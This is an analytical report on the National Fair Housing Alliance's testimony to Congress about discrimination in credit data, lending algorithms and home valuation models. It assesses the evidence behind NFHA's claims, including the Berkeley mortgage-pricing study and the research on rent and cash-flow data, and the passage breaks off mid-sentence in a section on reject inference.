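# National Fair Housing Alliance testimony to Congress on AI and algorithms in lending

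## What is the National Fair Housing Alliance, and when has it testified on algorithms?

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988, is a civil rights organisation in Washington, DC, that works against discrimination in housing and lending. It is the trade association for local fair housing groups across the United States. These non-profits take complaints, send out paired testers to see whether agents and lenders treat them alike, and file lawsuits. NFHA has variously reported having from 170 to a little over 200 member groups. Since 2019, its leaders have repeatedly testified to Congress that the data and formulas used in American lending perpetuate racial discrimination.

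Those formulas mostly start from the files of the three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), companies that record what people borrow and how they repay. A credit score is a number computed from such a file that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on a debt. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and to set the price of the loan.

Lisa Rice, NFHA's president and chief executive, has given most of the testimony. In an interview published by Regulation Innovation (2023), she recalled starting work for a civil rights organisation at 15. She later ran the Toledo Fair Housing Center in Ohio. Nikitra Bailey, the executive vice president, usually speaks for NFHA on housing supply and affordability, with algorithms as a secondary topic. A team led by Michael Akinwumi, an AI researcher, does the technical work. He co-wrote NFHA's framework for auditing algorithms with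 Rice and a colleague.

### The two statutes and the two tests

NFHA's complaint about lending models rests on two federal statutes, which Rice (2024) described to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and mortgage lending, and forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which roughly means having children at home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all kinds of creditors. Its list leaves out disability and familial status and adds marital status, age and what Rice calls "source of income" (the statute protects only income from public assistance). A mortgage lender must therefore comply with both laws, while a car lender must comply only with ECOA. Lawyers call the groups on these lists protected classes.

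There are two ways to prove a violation. One is to show disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers often call this intentional discrimination, but Rice points out that it only requires showing the difference in treatment, not prejudice or a wish to do harm. A lending model that used race as a variable would be a clear example.

Disparate impact is the harder test, and the one that matters most for algorithms, since few lenders would put race into a model openly. In Rice's statement it has three parts:

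1. A neutral policy disproportionately harms members of a protected class.
2. The policy does not advance a legitimate interest.
3. A less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

A violation needs the first part plus either of the other two. A gap between groups is never enough alone, and a lender does not have to give up a real business purpose to close one. Rice's example is a mortgage model that considers an applicant's arrest record. The rule does not mention race, but if arrests fall more heavily on one racial group, the model harms that group disproportionately. If an arrest also does not help predict default, the lender has no legitimate interest to weigh against the harm, and the model fails the second part. If arrests did predict default a little, the model would pass the second part, and the case would depend on whether another model could do the job with a smaller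 gap. Rice assumes, without citing evidence, that arrests have no predictive value, so the example is best read as an illustration of the test and not as a finding about any lender.

Stephen Hayes, a civil rights lawyer who had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), described the law in the same three parts to a House task force in 2021 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Equitable Algorithms*, 2021). Rice slightly overgeneralizes when she writes that the Supreme Court has approved disparate impact liability, because she doesn't separate the two statutes. The Court approved it for the Fair Housing Act in 2015. For ECOA, the test rests on the act's implementing regulation, which an agency can rewrite. NFHA sued the CFPB in May 2026 over changes to the bureau's ECOA rules.

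### From insurance scores to an AI team

NFHA first dealt with these questions in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it brought complaints and lawsuits against home insurers and reached settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. In its testimony, it keeps returning to the Prudential case. Rice (2021), in *How Invidious Discrimination Works and Hurts*, writes that the suit alleged, among other things, that Prudential drew its rating territories along racial lines and used credit scores to decide who could get a homeowner's policy. In 2024 Rice described the dispute as one about price. NFHA's analysis found that Black customers paid more than their risk explained, and its expert built an alternative to Prudential's model that had a less discriminatory outcome.

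That case, some twenty years before the AI hearings, had the elements of the disparate impact test: a neutral score, an uneven result and an available better model. It is weaker as proof of overcharging. The 2002 court decision that NFHA cites dealt with a motion to dismiss, when a judge asks whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true. The case then settled, so the finding of overcharging comes from one side's expert. Rice was careful to use the word "alleged" in her written statement, but she was less careful when she spoke the same day, saying the investigation "showed" that the scoring system overcharged Black consumers.

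NFHA turned to AI with its case against Facebook. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the company let advertisers exclude groups of users from seeing an advertisement. Rice (2024) writes in *AI Innovation Explored* that advertisers could exclude African-American, Hispanic or Asian-American audiences but not White ones. These options applied to advertisements for loans as well as homes and jobs. NFHA and other groups sued, and settled in March 2019.

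Facebook agreed to eight changes, which Rice (2021) lists in *Equitable Algorithms*. The central one was a separate portal for housing, employment and credit advertisements, with few targeting options. Facebook also promised a page where any user could search all the housing advertisements. Advertisers would have to certify that they obeyed anti-discrimination law, and Facebook would give them teaching material about it. The plaintiffs won regular meetings with the company and the right to test the platform, and NFHA would help train Facebook's staff. Facebook would also bring in academics and civil rights experts to study unintended bias in social media platforms' algorithms.

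The settlement's strongest terms covered the choices that advertisers made by hand. It required the company only to study the software that decides which users see a purchased advertisement. In a later agreement with the Justice Department, in January 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, committed to measuring and reducing bias in who sees housing advertisements.

Rice credits this litigation with persuading NFHA that it needed engineers of its own. By May 2021 it had what she called a "recently-launched" Tech Equity Initiative. By the autumn of 2023 this had become a Responsible AI division under Akinwumi, with five lines of work: fair access, data privacy, explanations for automated decisions, reliability, and the question of when a human should decide instead. NFHA now calls it the Responsible AI Lab. (Rice also told the House in 2021 that NFHA had worked on "tech bias" for almost 40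 years. It was 33 years old.)

NFHA's testimony defines "AI" broadly, as any computerised mechanism that finds patterns in data, analyses data by logic or fixed rules, or generates patterns. NFHA chose this breadth so that rules for AI would cover the automated systems already in use. The definition includes the credit scoring algorithm that Fair, Isaac and Company built in 1958, which Rice presents as an early example of AI. Much of the testimony about AI in lending therefore concerns ordinary credit scores and pricing formulas, and only a little concerns the machine learning that most people now associate with the term.

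### The hearings

A statement to Congress is an advocate's document, and the procedure for accepting it does not include checking its footnotes. A committee invites the witness, who can decline, as the heads of all three credit bureaus did when House Democrats invited them in 2017. The witness submits a written statement, and the chair enters it in the record "without objection". The witness then speaks for five minutes, and members take five minutes each for questions. Members can send more questions in writing afterwards, and Rice answered such questions after the hearings of February 2019, May 2021 and January 2024.

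On **26 February 2019**, Rice testified before the full House Financial Services Committee at a hearing on the credit bureaus. The hearing followed the 2017 Equifax breach, which exposed the data of about 148 million people. The printed record, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Who's Keeping Score?* (2019), lists two panels. The first was made up of the chief executives Mark Begor of Equifax, James Peck of TransUnion and Craig Boundy of Experian North America. Rice sat on the second with Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, Jennifer Brown of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, Edmund Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group and Thomas Brown, a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings. Her statement, *Missing Credit*, was about credit reporting and scoring. The Democratic chair, Maxine Waters, and the senior Republican, Patrick McHenry, both called the system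 broken, though McHenry's remedy was more competition.

No NFHA witness appeared at the next two hearings where one might expect to find the group. On 25 July 2019 the committee's task force on financial technology discussed alternative data, which is information that credit bureau files usually lack, such as rent payments or the money moving through a bank account. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (2020) lists the witnesses as Wu, Aaron Rieke of the research group Upturn, the law professor Kristin Johnson, Lawrance Evans of the Government Accountability Office and Dave Girouard of the online lending company Upstart. On 12 February 2020 the AI task force heard from Rayid Ghani, Makada Henry-Nickie, Michael Kearns, Philip Thomas and Bari Williams on bias in financial services. The 2020 hearing is easy to confuse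 with a later one at which Rice did speak, because the record of the 2020 hearing is also titled *Equitable Algorithms* (2021).

On **24 February 2021**, Rice testified before the committee's oversight subcommittee, which was examining lending discrimination in general. Her statement has a section headed "Biased Technology", with eight recommendations, and a long passage on testing estate agents. It also cites an estimate by researchers at Berkeley that Black and Latino borrowers overpay for mortgages by $765 million a year. Rice or Bailey repeated that figure at most later appearances.

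On **7 May 2021**, Rice testified by video at the AI task force's second *Equitable Algorithms* hearing, the only known NFHA testimony to that task force. She told members that the data were flawed, that the technicians had no training in how technology discriminates, and that regulators lacked the means to detect discrimination. The other witnesses were Hayes; Melissa Koide of FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies new data and technology in lending; Kareem Saleh of FairPlay; and Girouard. Several had a stake in the issue. Saleh sells software for making lending models fairer, Girouard's company runs such a model, and Hayes's law firm was then the independent monitor of Girouard's company.

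Members did little to test Rice's evidence at that hearing. Only Democrats questioned her, and the four Republicans who asked questions spent nearly all their time with Girouard. Rice had suggested that synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones) could help build better models. In a friendly exchange with Representative Jake Auchincloss, she narrowed that claim, saying that she meant data for research and education only and that lenders should not use much of it to build real systems.

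*Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* (Rice, 2023), dated 27 October 2023, is addressed to the Senate's AI Forum on "high impact" uses. Senate leaders convened the forums as discussions, not committee hearings, so the statement should not count as testimony in the strict sense.

On **31 January 2024**, a Senate Banking subcommittee on housing heard Rice with two others: Vanessa Perry, a professor and interim dean at George Washington University's business school, and Nicholas Schmidt, who founded SolasAI, a company that finds and reduces bias in automated decisions. The hearing record is the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2026). The subject had widened by then, and Rice's statement covers tenant screening and rent-setting software, home valuation, and chatbots. She said it was "not immediately clear" how lenders were using large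 language models. The senior Republican, Cynthia Lummis, recalled that Rice had already come to her office to explain how AI could do harm.

On **23 July 2024**, Rice returned to the full House committee, five days after its bipartisan working group published a staff report on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Legislators Take Aim at AI Fueled Bias in Housing*, the committee heard six witnesses, and some warned against rushing into legislation. Rice's statement reuses much of her January text and adds more history, including the fuller account of the Facebook case.

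Bailey's appearances deal with algorithms more briefly. A short passage of *Nikitra Bailey’s Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Housing and Insurance* (2024), given to the House subcommittee on 20 March 2024, cites the Berkeley figure and criticizes automated home valuations. *Building Our Future* (Bailey, 2025), from 4 March 2025, puts AI last of thirteen issues. The first is the new administration's cuts to fair housing enforcement, and most of the others concern the cost and supply of homes. Bailey did not mention algorithms in her oral statement (2025) to the full committee at a hearing on housing supply on 3 December 2025.

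NFHA appears to have had no witness at a hearing on algorithms in 2026, but it did send a letter. In July, Waters, by then the committee's senior Democrat in the minority, asked the public for views on AI in financial services. The National Fair Housing Alliance replied with *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), dated 14 August. The letter addresses a few of her questions, including what explanation a rejected borrower should get and who should be liable when a vendor's model discriminates.

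## How does NFHA say that credit data and lending models discriminate, and does its evidence hold?

Most of Rice's argument is about the data that lenders feed into their models. She says that past discrimination damaged the borrowing histories of people of colour, that credit bureaus treat the damage as neutral information about risk, and that a model trained on those files repeats the pattern even if race is not one of its variables. The history behind this is mostly sound, but the numbers are less reliable, and in 2019 Rice applied the most important one to the wrong lenders.

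### From redlining to the credit file

*Missing Credit* (Rice, 2019) begins with the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency founded in 1933 to refinance homeowners facing foreclosure. HOLC graded neighbourhoods on maps from A (green, "best") to D (red, "hazardous"), and its survey form had a line for the number of Black residents. Rice cites an area of Los Angeles that HOLC graded red although only 2% of its residents were Black. The surveyor also noted Mexican and Japanese families. Redlining, which means refusing to lend in an area because of who lives there, is named after these maps.

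The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, then wrote underwriting rules that described people of colour as "incompatible racial elements". It also favoured developments whose deeds barred people of colour from buying. Rice says that the government backed more than $120 billion in mortgages between 1934 and 1962, and that less than 2% of the loans went to people of colour.

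Historians agree that the FHA discriminated, but they disagree about the role of HOLC's maps. Amy Hillier argued in 2003 that lenders were avoiding Black neighbourhoods before HOLC mapped them, and that few lenders ever saw the maps. Price Fishback and other economic historians later found that the FHA was excluding those neighbourhoods before the maps existed, and that HOLC itself had made loans there. Rice, however, cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who found long-run declines in home ownership, house values, rents and credit scores in areas with low grades. She concedes that HOLC did not invent redlining, but writes that the FHA built on its system. If Fishback is right, she is mistaken about that, but the mistake does not undermine her argument, which depends only on federal policy having steered mortgages away from Black neighbourhoods, whichever agency was responsible.

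Rice writes that subprime lenders and sellers of predatory land contracts moved into the low-graded areas when mainstream lenders left. NFHA calls the result the dual credit market, in which banks and other mainstream lenders concentrate in white areas, while payday lenders, subprime lenders and cheque cashers concentrate in communities of colour. An analysis by the property website Trulia, made with NFHA, found 35.1% fewer traditional banking establishments in communities of colour than in majority-white areas, and twice as many of the alternatives. Rice told the Senate in 2024 that income does not explain this, since banks were closing branches faster in affluent Black neighbourhoods than in low-income non-Black ones. That is decent evidence against a purely economic explanation, although it concerns closures and not where branches were originally located.

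The split matters for credit data because many of the alternative lenders do not report on-time payments to the bureaus. But if a borrower falls behind and the lender passes the debt to a collector, the collection reaches the bureaus.

Suppose a woman takes a two-year loan from a lender that doesn't report on-time payments. She makes 23 of her 24 monthly payments on time but misses the last one, and the debt goes to a collector. Her credit file contains only the collection. A man who has the same loan from a bank and also misses only his last payment has 23 on-time payments on file alongside the missed one. A model that uses only their credit files can't detect that the two repaid their loans identically.

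Rice expects someone in this position to have either no score or a score that overstates the risk. Having no score is more likely. Kambara and Luce (2025) write in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that files holding only collections or closed accounts are unlikely to contain enough information for a score.

### Denials, bad loans and thin savings

Discrimination can also damage a borrower's credit file directly. A borrower unfairly turned down by one bank has to apply to another, and perhaps a third, and each application can add an inquiry to the file and lower the credit score. Rice is right that this can happen, but the effect is probably small for large loans, because FICO, the most widely used brand of score, counts several mortgage or car-loan inquiries within a short period as one.

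There is good older evidence that lenders denied applicants unfairly. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2018) describe a well-known study of Boston mortgage applications from 1990. Lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants, but would have rejected 20% of white applicants with the same financial and property characteristics.

Rice's own evidence here is a test of car dealers. In 2017 NFHA sent pairs of testers to eight franchised dealerships in Virginia to ask about the same vehicle within 24 hours of each other. The non-white tester in each pair had the better credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. Even so, non-white testers received more expensive pricing options 62.5% of the time, and white testers received more financing options 75% of the time. If NFHA ran one test per dealership, those percentages represent five and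 six of the eight tests.

Eight coin tosses produce five or more heads over a third of the time, so the result cannot support a rate for Virginia, let alone the country. It is somewhat stronger evidence than that comparison suggests, because a fair dealer should have favoured the better-qualified tester. The average extra cost that Rice reports, $2,662.56 over the life of the loan, covers only the testers who "experienced discrimination". Because salespeople made these offers, the test is not evidence about an algorithm, though it may help explain how a borrower ends up with an expensive loan.

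The evidence is stronger for Rice's claims about the subprime boom of the 2000s. She says that lenders steered borrowers of colour who qualified for ordinary loans into abusive ones, and that many then defaulted because of the loans' terms. One study that Bartlett and colleagues summarise found Black borrowers 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a high-cost mortgage after accounting for credit characteristics, in a market where 14.8% of loans were high-cost. The Justice Department also reached large settlements over such pricing, including one in 2011 in which Bank of America agreed to pay $335 million on behalf of the lender Countrywide. Rice says the defaults stayed on victims' credit records as ordinary defaults, because the settlements typically did not require anyone to correct the records and, where they did, many of the victims could not be found.

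The last link in the chain is wealth. Households with small savings borrow more of what their cards allow, which raises their credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use. A debt of $3,000 is 30% of a $10,000 limit but 75% of a $4,000 limit. Rice told the House in July 2024 that utilisation makes up 30% of a score. (FICO gives that weight to the whole category of amounts owed, of which utilisation is one part.)

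In 2019 Rice went further and argued that credit scores mostly measure how wealthy people are, not whether they are willing or able to repay. But wealth is part of the ability to repay. A family without savings is more likely to miss a payment after losing a job, whatever the reason it has no savings. Rice tends not to distinguish between the claim that scores overstate the risk of lending to people of colour and the claim that discrimination has actually made them riskier borrowers. Better data could correct an overstated risk, but even a perfectly accurate score would still disadvantage people whom discrimination had made riskier borrowers.

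### What the models add

In May 2021, Rice set out her objections to the models themselves. One of them was that the training data leave people out. A lender observes repayment only on the loans it approves, so a model learns little about the kinds of applicants lenders usually reject. Reject inference is an attempt to fill that gap. If every lender declines people whose files contain only a collection, nobody finds out how many of them would have repaid like the woman in the example, and the model's estimate is never corrected.

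The most relevant research is *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, which Rice cites in her January 2024 statement. They found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information, not because the scoring formulas fit them badly. They estimated that equally precise scores for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals.

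Noise differs from bias, though, because a noisy score is too low for some people and too high for others. It hurts a group whose average score is below the lender's cut-off, because the lender can't tell which members are good risks. So Blattner and Nelson support Rice on thin files, but not her claim that models probably rate underserved borrowers as riskier than they are. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) refers to research that found racial gaps in default that other variables did not explain. If anything, those gaps suggest that models rate underserved borrowers as less risky than they are.

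Rice also warns of feedback loops, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. In her clearest example, a platform shows an advertisement mostly to men, so mostly men click on it, and the platform then shows it to even more men. Her lending example is weaker. She suggests that pricing systems tuned for profit charge Black and Latino borrowers more because they shop around less, which she attributes to their living in areas with few banks. This may well happen, but in this account segregation raises prices, and that becomes a loop only if the higher price then worsens the borrower's record or options. A better example is a denial that leads to more inquiries, which lower the borrower's score and lead to another denial, though she doesn't measure how strong this effect is.

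Rice also said in her February 2021 statement that many lenders avoid testing their models for bias, or use crude methods, because they fear that testing will expose them to liability. She gave no source. The incentive is plausible, since a bad test result could become evidence in a lawsuit, but her statement does not show how common the practice is.

### The Berkeley study and the $765 million

For evidence that lending algorithms discriminate today, NFHA relies mainly on one study, by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace, then all at the University of California, Berkeley. When one group pays more for loans, a lender can usually reply that the group is riskier in some way the researcher can't see. The Berkeley team avoided this objection by studying mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. These two government-sponsored companies buy loans from lenders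 and take over the risk of default, for a fee that depends on a published grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender pays the same fee for any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so if one group still pays a higher rate, credit risk can't be the reason.

In the 2018 draft, Black and Latino home buyers paid interest rates 16.9 basis points higher than others (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The grid and the timing of the loans explained 8.3 of these, leaving 8.6. Comparing borrowers within the same county and lender reduced the gap to 5.6. A gap of 5.6 to 8.6 basis points costs a borrower roughly $100 to $150 a year on the average mortgage of $175,000. For refinancing, the gap was 1 to 3 basis points.

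The team scaled these gaps up to get a national total. Black and Latino borrowers held about 13.2% of a $9.09 trillion mortgage market, or $1.2 trillion. The team assumed that 80% of loans were refinancings and 20% were purchases. With gaps of 1 basis point on refinancings and 6 on purchases, the weighted average is 2 basis points, or about $240 million a year. With gaps of 3 and 9, it is 4.2 basis points, or about $500 million. The draft therefore gives a range of $250 million to $500 million.

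That range covers all lenders, but in 2019 Rice told the House that it was the overcharge "just in the FinTech space alone". Fintech lenders take applications online and use algorithms to decide on them, so this plain error turned a finding about the whole market into one about algorithms.

The team's June 2019 draft raised the total to $765 million and reported that fintech lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The total changed again when a journal published the study as *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022).

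| Version | Extra interest per year, all lenders | Loans studied | Gap at fintech lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 draft | $250–500 million | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Almost the same on purchases (5.3 basis points, against 5.6 overall) |
| June 2019 draft | $765 million | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders |
| 2022 article | Over $450 million | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FHA | Similar on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, smaller on some FHA loans |

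In February 2021, Rice correctly attributed the $765 million to traditional and fintech lenders together. In May 2021 and in both of her 2024 statements, she put the figure directly after a sentence about fintech lenders, so a reader would naturally attribute it to them alone. That sentence quotes the 2018 draft's statement that algorithms had "not removed discrimination, but may have shifted the mode". By 2024, the published figure was about 40% lower than the one she was still using.

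Rice also left out what the team called silver linings. In the 2018 draft, face-to-face lenders rejected Black and Latino applicants about 4% more often, while fintech lenders showed no such bias, though the team acknowledged that its data on rejections were weaker than its data on prices. The gaps also seemed to shrink between 2008 and 2015, which the team linked to online competition and easier shopping. The algorithms still charged Black and Latino borrowers more, but these findings make the study a poor basis for saying that algorithms are worse than the loan officers they replaced.

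Bartlett and colleagues hypothesized in 2018 that lenders "may" extract more profit from borrowers who shop less, and said they were still studying the causes. Rice kept that caution in 2021, but in July 2024 she said the research "shows" that lenders use risk-based pricing to drive profit.

### Did the borrowers really pay more?

Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, raise a more basic objection, which is that an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. A borrower can pay "discount points" upfront in return for a lower rate. Each point costs 1% of the loan, or $2,000 on a $200,000 mortgage. A borrower who is short of cash can instead take a higher rate and receive a credit towards the closing costs. If Black and Latino borrowers choose that option more often, they will pay higher rates even when every lender offers everyone the same terms.

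Bhutta and Hizmo tested this on FHA-insured purchase loans from 2014 and 2015, for which they had rates, points and fees. Black borrowers paid rates about 8 basis points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid about 10 basis points more. Once they adjusted for credit score, place, week and lender, the gap was 2 to 3 basis points, and differences in points offset it. The schedule linking points to rates was virtually identical for each group, and total fees did not differ. They kept these conclusions in the journal version (Bhutta and Hizmo 2021).

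Bhutta and Hizmo criticize the Berkeley study because it lacked direct data on points. Bartlett and colleagues had tried to check whether points could account for their result, but that check is weaker evidence than direct data would be. However, Bhutta and Hizmo studied a different part of the market from the one in the 2018 draft, so they showed only that points could explain the Berkeley gap.

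Bhutta and Hizmo also found that lenders earned about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers than from white borrowers, because Black borrowers took more loans with high rates and low points, which are more profitable. They thought differences in cash or preference were the more likely reason for those choices, but they could not rule out that lenders had steered borrowers towards those loans. They also did not examine who gets a loan.

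Later work has not settled whether Black and Latino borrowers pay more overall than others of equal risk. In *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, David Zhang and Paul Willen argue that some standard methods of detecting discrimination can give false results when borrowers choose from a menu of rates and fees. They call this a "menu problem". Stephen Popick (2022) modelled rates and points together and did find disparities. NFHA can safely conclude from this literature only that Black and Latino borrowers pay somewhat higher interest rates than others of equal risk.

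### Low scores, errors and missing scores

Rice's other statistics mostly describe real gaps but don't establish the conclusions she draws from them. She cites a CFPB study of about 200,000 consumers in which the median score was at the 34th percentile in majority non-white zip codes and at the 52nd in majority-white ones. The bureau was comparing the scores that consumers buy with those that lenders buy. It grouped people by the racial makeup of their zip codes, not by their own race, and the gap in scores could reflect biased credit files, real differences in repayment or both.

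Rice says one in four consumers in a Federal Trade Commission study found errors that could hurt their credit scores. The headline of the press release she cites in her footnote gives a figure of 5%, for consumers whose errors could lead to worse loan terms. Both figures are legitimate, but the 5% figure is more relevant to lending, and neither is evidence of a racial difference.

In both 2024 statements, Rice said that roughly one-third of Black and Latino people have no credit score. Her source was CFPB research on 2010 data, which put the share at a little over a quarter for each group. In June 2025 the bureau corrected the national estimates behind that research. Its old sample had omitted people whose files held only collections, closed accounts or deferred student loans, so the bureau had counted them as credit invisible, meaning they had no file. It would have counted the woman with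 23 good payments as credit invisible too.

The correction cut the credit-invisible share of adults in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%. It weakens Rice's claim less than that drop suggests, because most of the people reclassified moved into the group with a file but no score. The total share of adults without a score therefore fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. The decline by 2020 was larger, to 12.5% without a score, including 2.7% with no file. Kambara and Luce did not break the new figures down by race, so they offer no replacement for Rice's "one-third", but Rice was using a rounded-up number from 2010 to describe 2024.

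### Automated home valuations

A mortgage also depends on the value of the house, which lenders increasingly use software to estimate. Rice argues that these models repeat past undervaluation because they learn from earlier sales, and that they work best in suburbs of similar houses, which tend to be mostly white. Both points are reasonable, but the size of the undervaluation varies widely in her testimony. In 2021 she cited a finding that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods at 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. In July 2024 she gave a figure of 43% and cited another study in which values in white neighbourhoods were nearly 250% higher than in similar Black ones, which, if taken literally, means homes in the Black neighbourhoods were valued about 70% lower.

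Rice also told the House that in some cases automated valuations had "only a 15% rate of accuracy in Black communities". The figure has no footnote and appears among the results of a hackathon that NFHA held in June 2023. She does not say which models the teams tested, on how many homes, or how close an estimate had to be to count as accurate.

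## What data and methods does NFHA say would make lending fairer?

NFHA doesn't want lenders to give up statistical models. Most of Rice's technical remedies would either give the models more information about people with thin credit files or make lenders consider how a model treats different groups when choosing one. The case for more data is good, although Rice overstates the evidence on rent. Her proposals about models raise the question of how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller racial gap, which can't be answered with statistics alone.

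### Rent records

Rent payments are an obvious first addition to credit files, because rent is usually a tenant's largest regular bill and few files include it. Rice told the House in 2019 that less than 1% did. The bureaus accept rent data, but most landlords don't send any. Wu (2019) testified to the fintech task force in July that many landlords are small owners who might find it cumbersome to report on one or two units.

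Rice's evidence that rent predicts mortgage repayment is a 2018 analysis by Laurie Goodman and Jun Zhu of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. In May 2021 Rice summarised it as showing that borrowers who missed no housing payment for two years then paid their mortgages on time for the next three. Goodman and Zhu studied people who already had mortgages, not renters, and found that those who missed no payments for two years rarely defaulted later. Even among borrowers with credit scores below 700 and loans of 80% to 95% of the home's value, only 1.14% of those with no missed payments in that period became seriously delinquent, according to DS News.

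Goodman and Zhu then compared housing costs and found that owners and renters with similar incomes paid similar amounts, except at incomes under $20,000 or over $120,000. They conclude from these two findings, in their Urban Institute post, that rent history is "likely a strong predictor" of mortgage default.

That is a reasonable inference, but nobody in the study moved from renting to owning. Mortgage borrowers have already passed a lender's checks, unlike the tenants NFHA most wants to help. Owners also face repair bills that tenants don't. DS News reports that NFHA paid for the study. Rice's 2019 and 2021 statements don't mention it.

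Rice said in 2019 that rent reporting must come with tenant protection laws "to curtail fraud and abuse", but she didn't say which laws. Wu and Rieke (2019) were more specific at the July hearing, pointing out that some state and local laws let tenants withhold rent over bad conditions. If a tenant does this for two winter months because the heating is broken, a database that records only whether the rent arrived will show two missed payments, and the tenant's score may fall for using a legal right.

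Wu thought the most promising schemes add on-time payments without adding new reports of late ones. She also wanted tenants to give written consent. These safeguards would help, but a lender that sees 22 payments in 24 months might infer that the other two were late or missed.

Wu was more worried about gas and electricity bills. Between 17% and 38% of low-income and energy-assistance customers are behind on them, depending on the data, so compulsory monthly reporting could damage many people's credit files. Employers and insurers also check these files, and an empty file can be better for the person being checked than a bad one. Wu therefore preferred separate "second chance" scores for people whom ordinary scoring leaves out. Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, thought the benefits of adding data were worth the risks, Banking Dive reported.

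More rent data would not necessarily narrow the racial homeownership gap. The Urban Institute noted that structural inequities make it harder for Black households to pay rent and utilities on time, according to Hogan (2022) in *UI Explores Rental History in Closing Racial Homeownership Gap*.

In 2019, Rice also proposed that credit bureaus reject negative data from any lender that doesn't report on-time payments. If a bureau applied this rule to collectors as well, it would delete the collection from the file of the woman who made 23 of her 24 payments. But the collection is the only item in her file, so she would still have no score.

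### Bank-account data

But her bank account would show all 23 payments. In cash-flow underwriting, a lender uses such records, with the customer's permission, to see income, spending and balances. Rice's source is FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019). The study used data from six non-bank companies that already used cash-flow underwriting: Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal. FinRegLab and the consultants Charles River Associates compared the companies' cash-flow measures with how their loans turned out.

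FinRegLab reported in *Six-Lender Study Finds Cash-Flow Data Useful for Extending Credit* that cash-flow measures predicted repayment and helped to separate good risks from bad among borrowers with similar traditional credit scores. The second result matters most because it means bank records hold information that credit scores miss.

In July 2024 Rice said that cash-flow data can predict risk better than traditional credit scores alone and may widen access to credit. Her statement fairly summarizes a study of six companies, but those companies made unsecured loans to consumers and small businesses, and much of her testimony is about mortgages. The study also couldn't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

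In 2021 Koide told the AI task force that research on machine learning was mixed. Some studies suggested that it widened access to credit when lenders applied it to bureau data, but others found mixed or even negative effects when lenders added a supplementary data source. A 2025 FinRegLab study of machine learning with both kinds of data, summarised in SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, had more encouraging results. It compared several models' predictions with outcomes on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model that used both bureau and cash-flow data predicted best in every subgroup, and approved the most people in most subgroups at most risk thresholds. Machine learning on bureau data alone generally came second.

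Rice goes too far when she contrasts cash-flow data with measures that "reflect a borrower's wealth", because a bank balance is a direct measure of wealth. Wu warned in 2019 that any financial data will probably show racial disparities, for the same reasons that credit scores do. Lenders can use better data to find good borrowers whom the scores miss, but they still have to check whether the gap between groups gets smaller.

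With bank account data, privacy is a bigger problem than coverage. Wu counted 14 million consumers without a bank account, though FinRegLab puts the share of households with a bank or prepaid account above 96%. Card purchases can reveal where people shop and which political causes they support, and a debt collector could use the records to take money as soon as wages arrive. Wu wanted consent to cover one purpose and then expire, and wanted consumers to have the option of sharing amounts without the names of shops.

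Rieke distinguished "conventional" alternative data, such as bills and bank records, from "fringe" data, such as social media activity or the brand of a person's phone. Default rates differ significantly between Apple and Android users, but a lender that relied on this difference would be using a stereotype about affluence and would learn very little about the individual applicant.

### Newer credit scores for mortgages

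Some of the extra data can reach mortgage lenders through new credit scores. In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 to replace Classic FICO. Classic FICO can't reliably score about 53 million people, according to FHLBank San Francisco's *Using Rental Payment History in Mortgage Underwriting Is a Promising Strategy*. In July 2025 the agency's director announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

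Rice told the House in 2024 that the new scores would be more inclusive because they count rent, utility and phone payments. They can count those payments only if someone has reported them to a credit bureau, so paying rent doesn't help a tenant's score under either formula if the landlord reports nothing.

### Learning from declined applicants

Even better data about applicants doesn't show whether the declined ones would have repaid. Reject inference is a way to estimate this. In one version, "fuzzy augmentation", a model trained on approved borrowers might give a declined applicant a 30% chance of default. The lender then adds the applicant to the training data twice, as a default with a weight of 0.3 and as a repaid loan with a weight of 0.7. Because the 30% comes from the old model, if that model overestimates the risk of people with little credit history, the new model will learn the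 same mistake.

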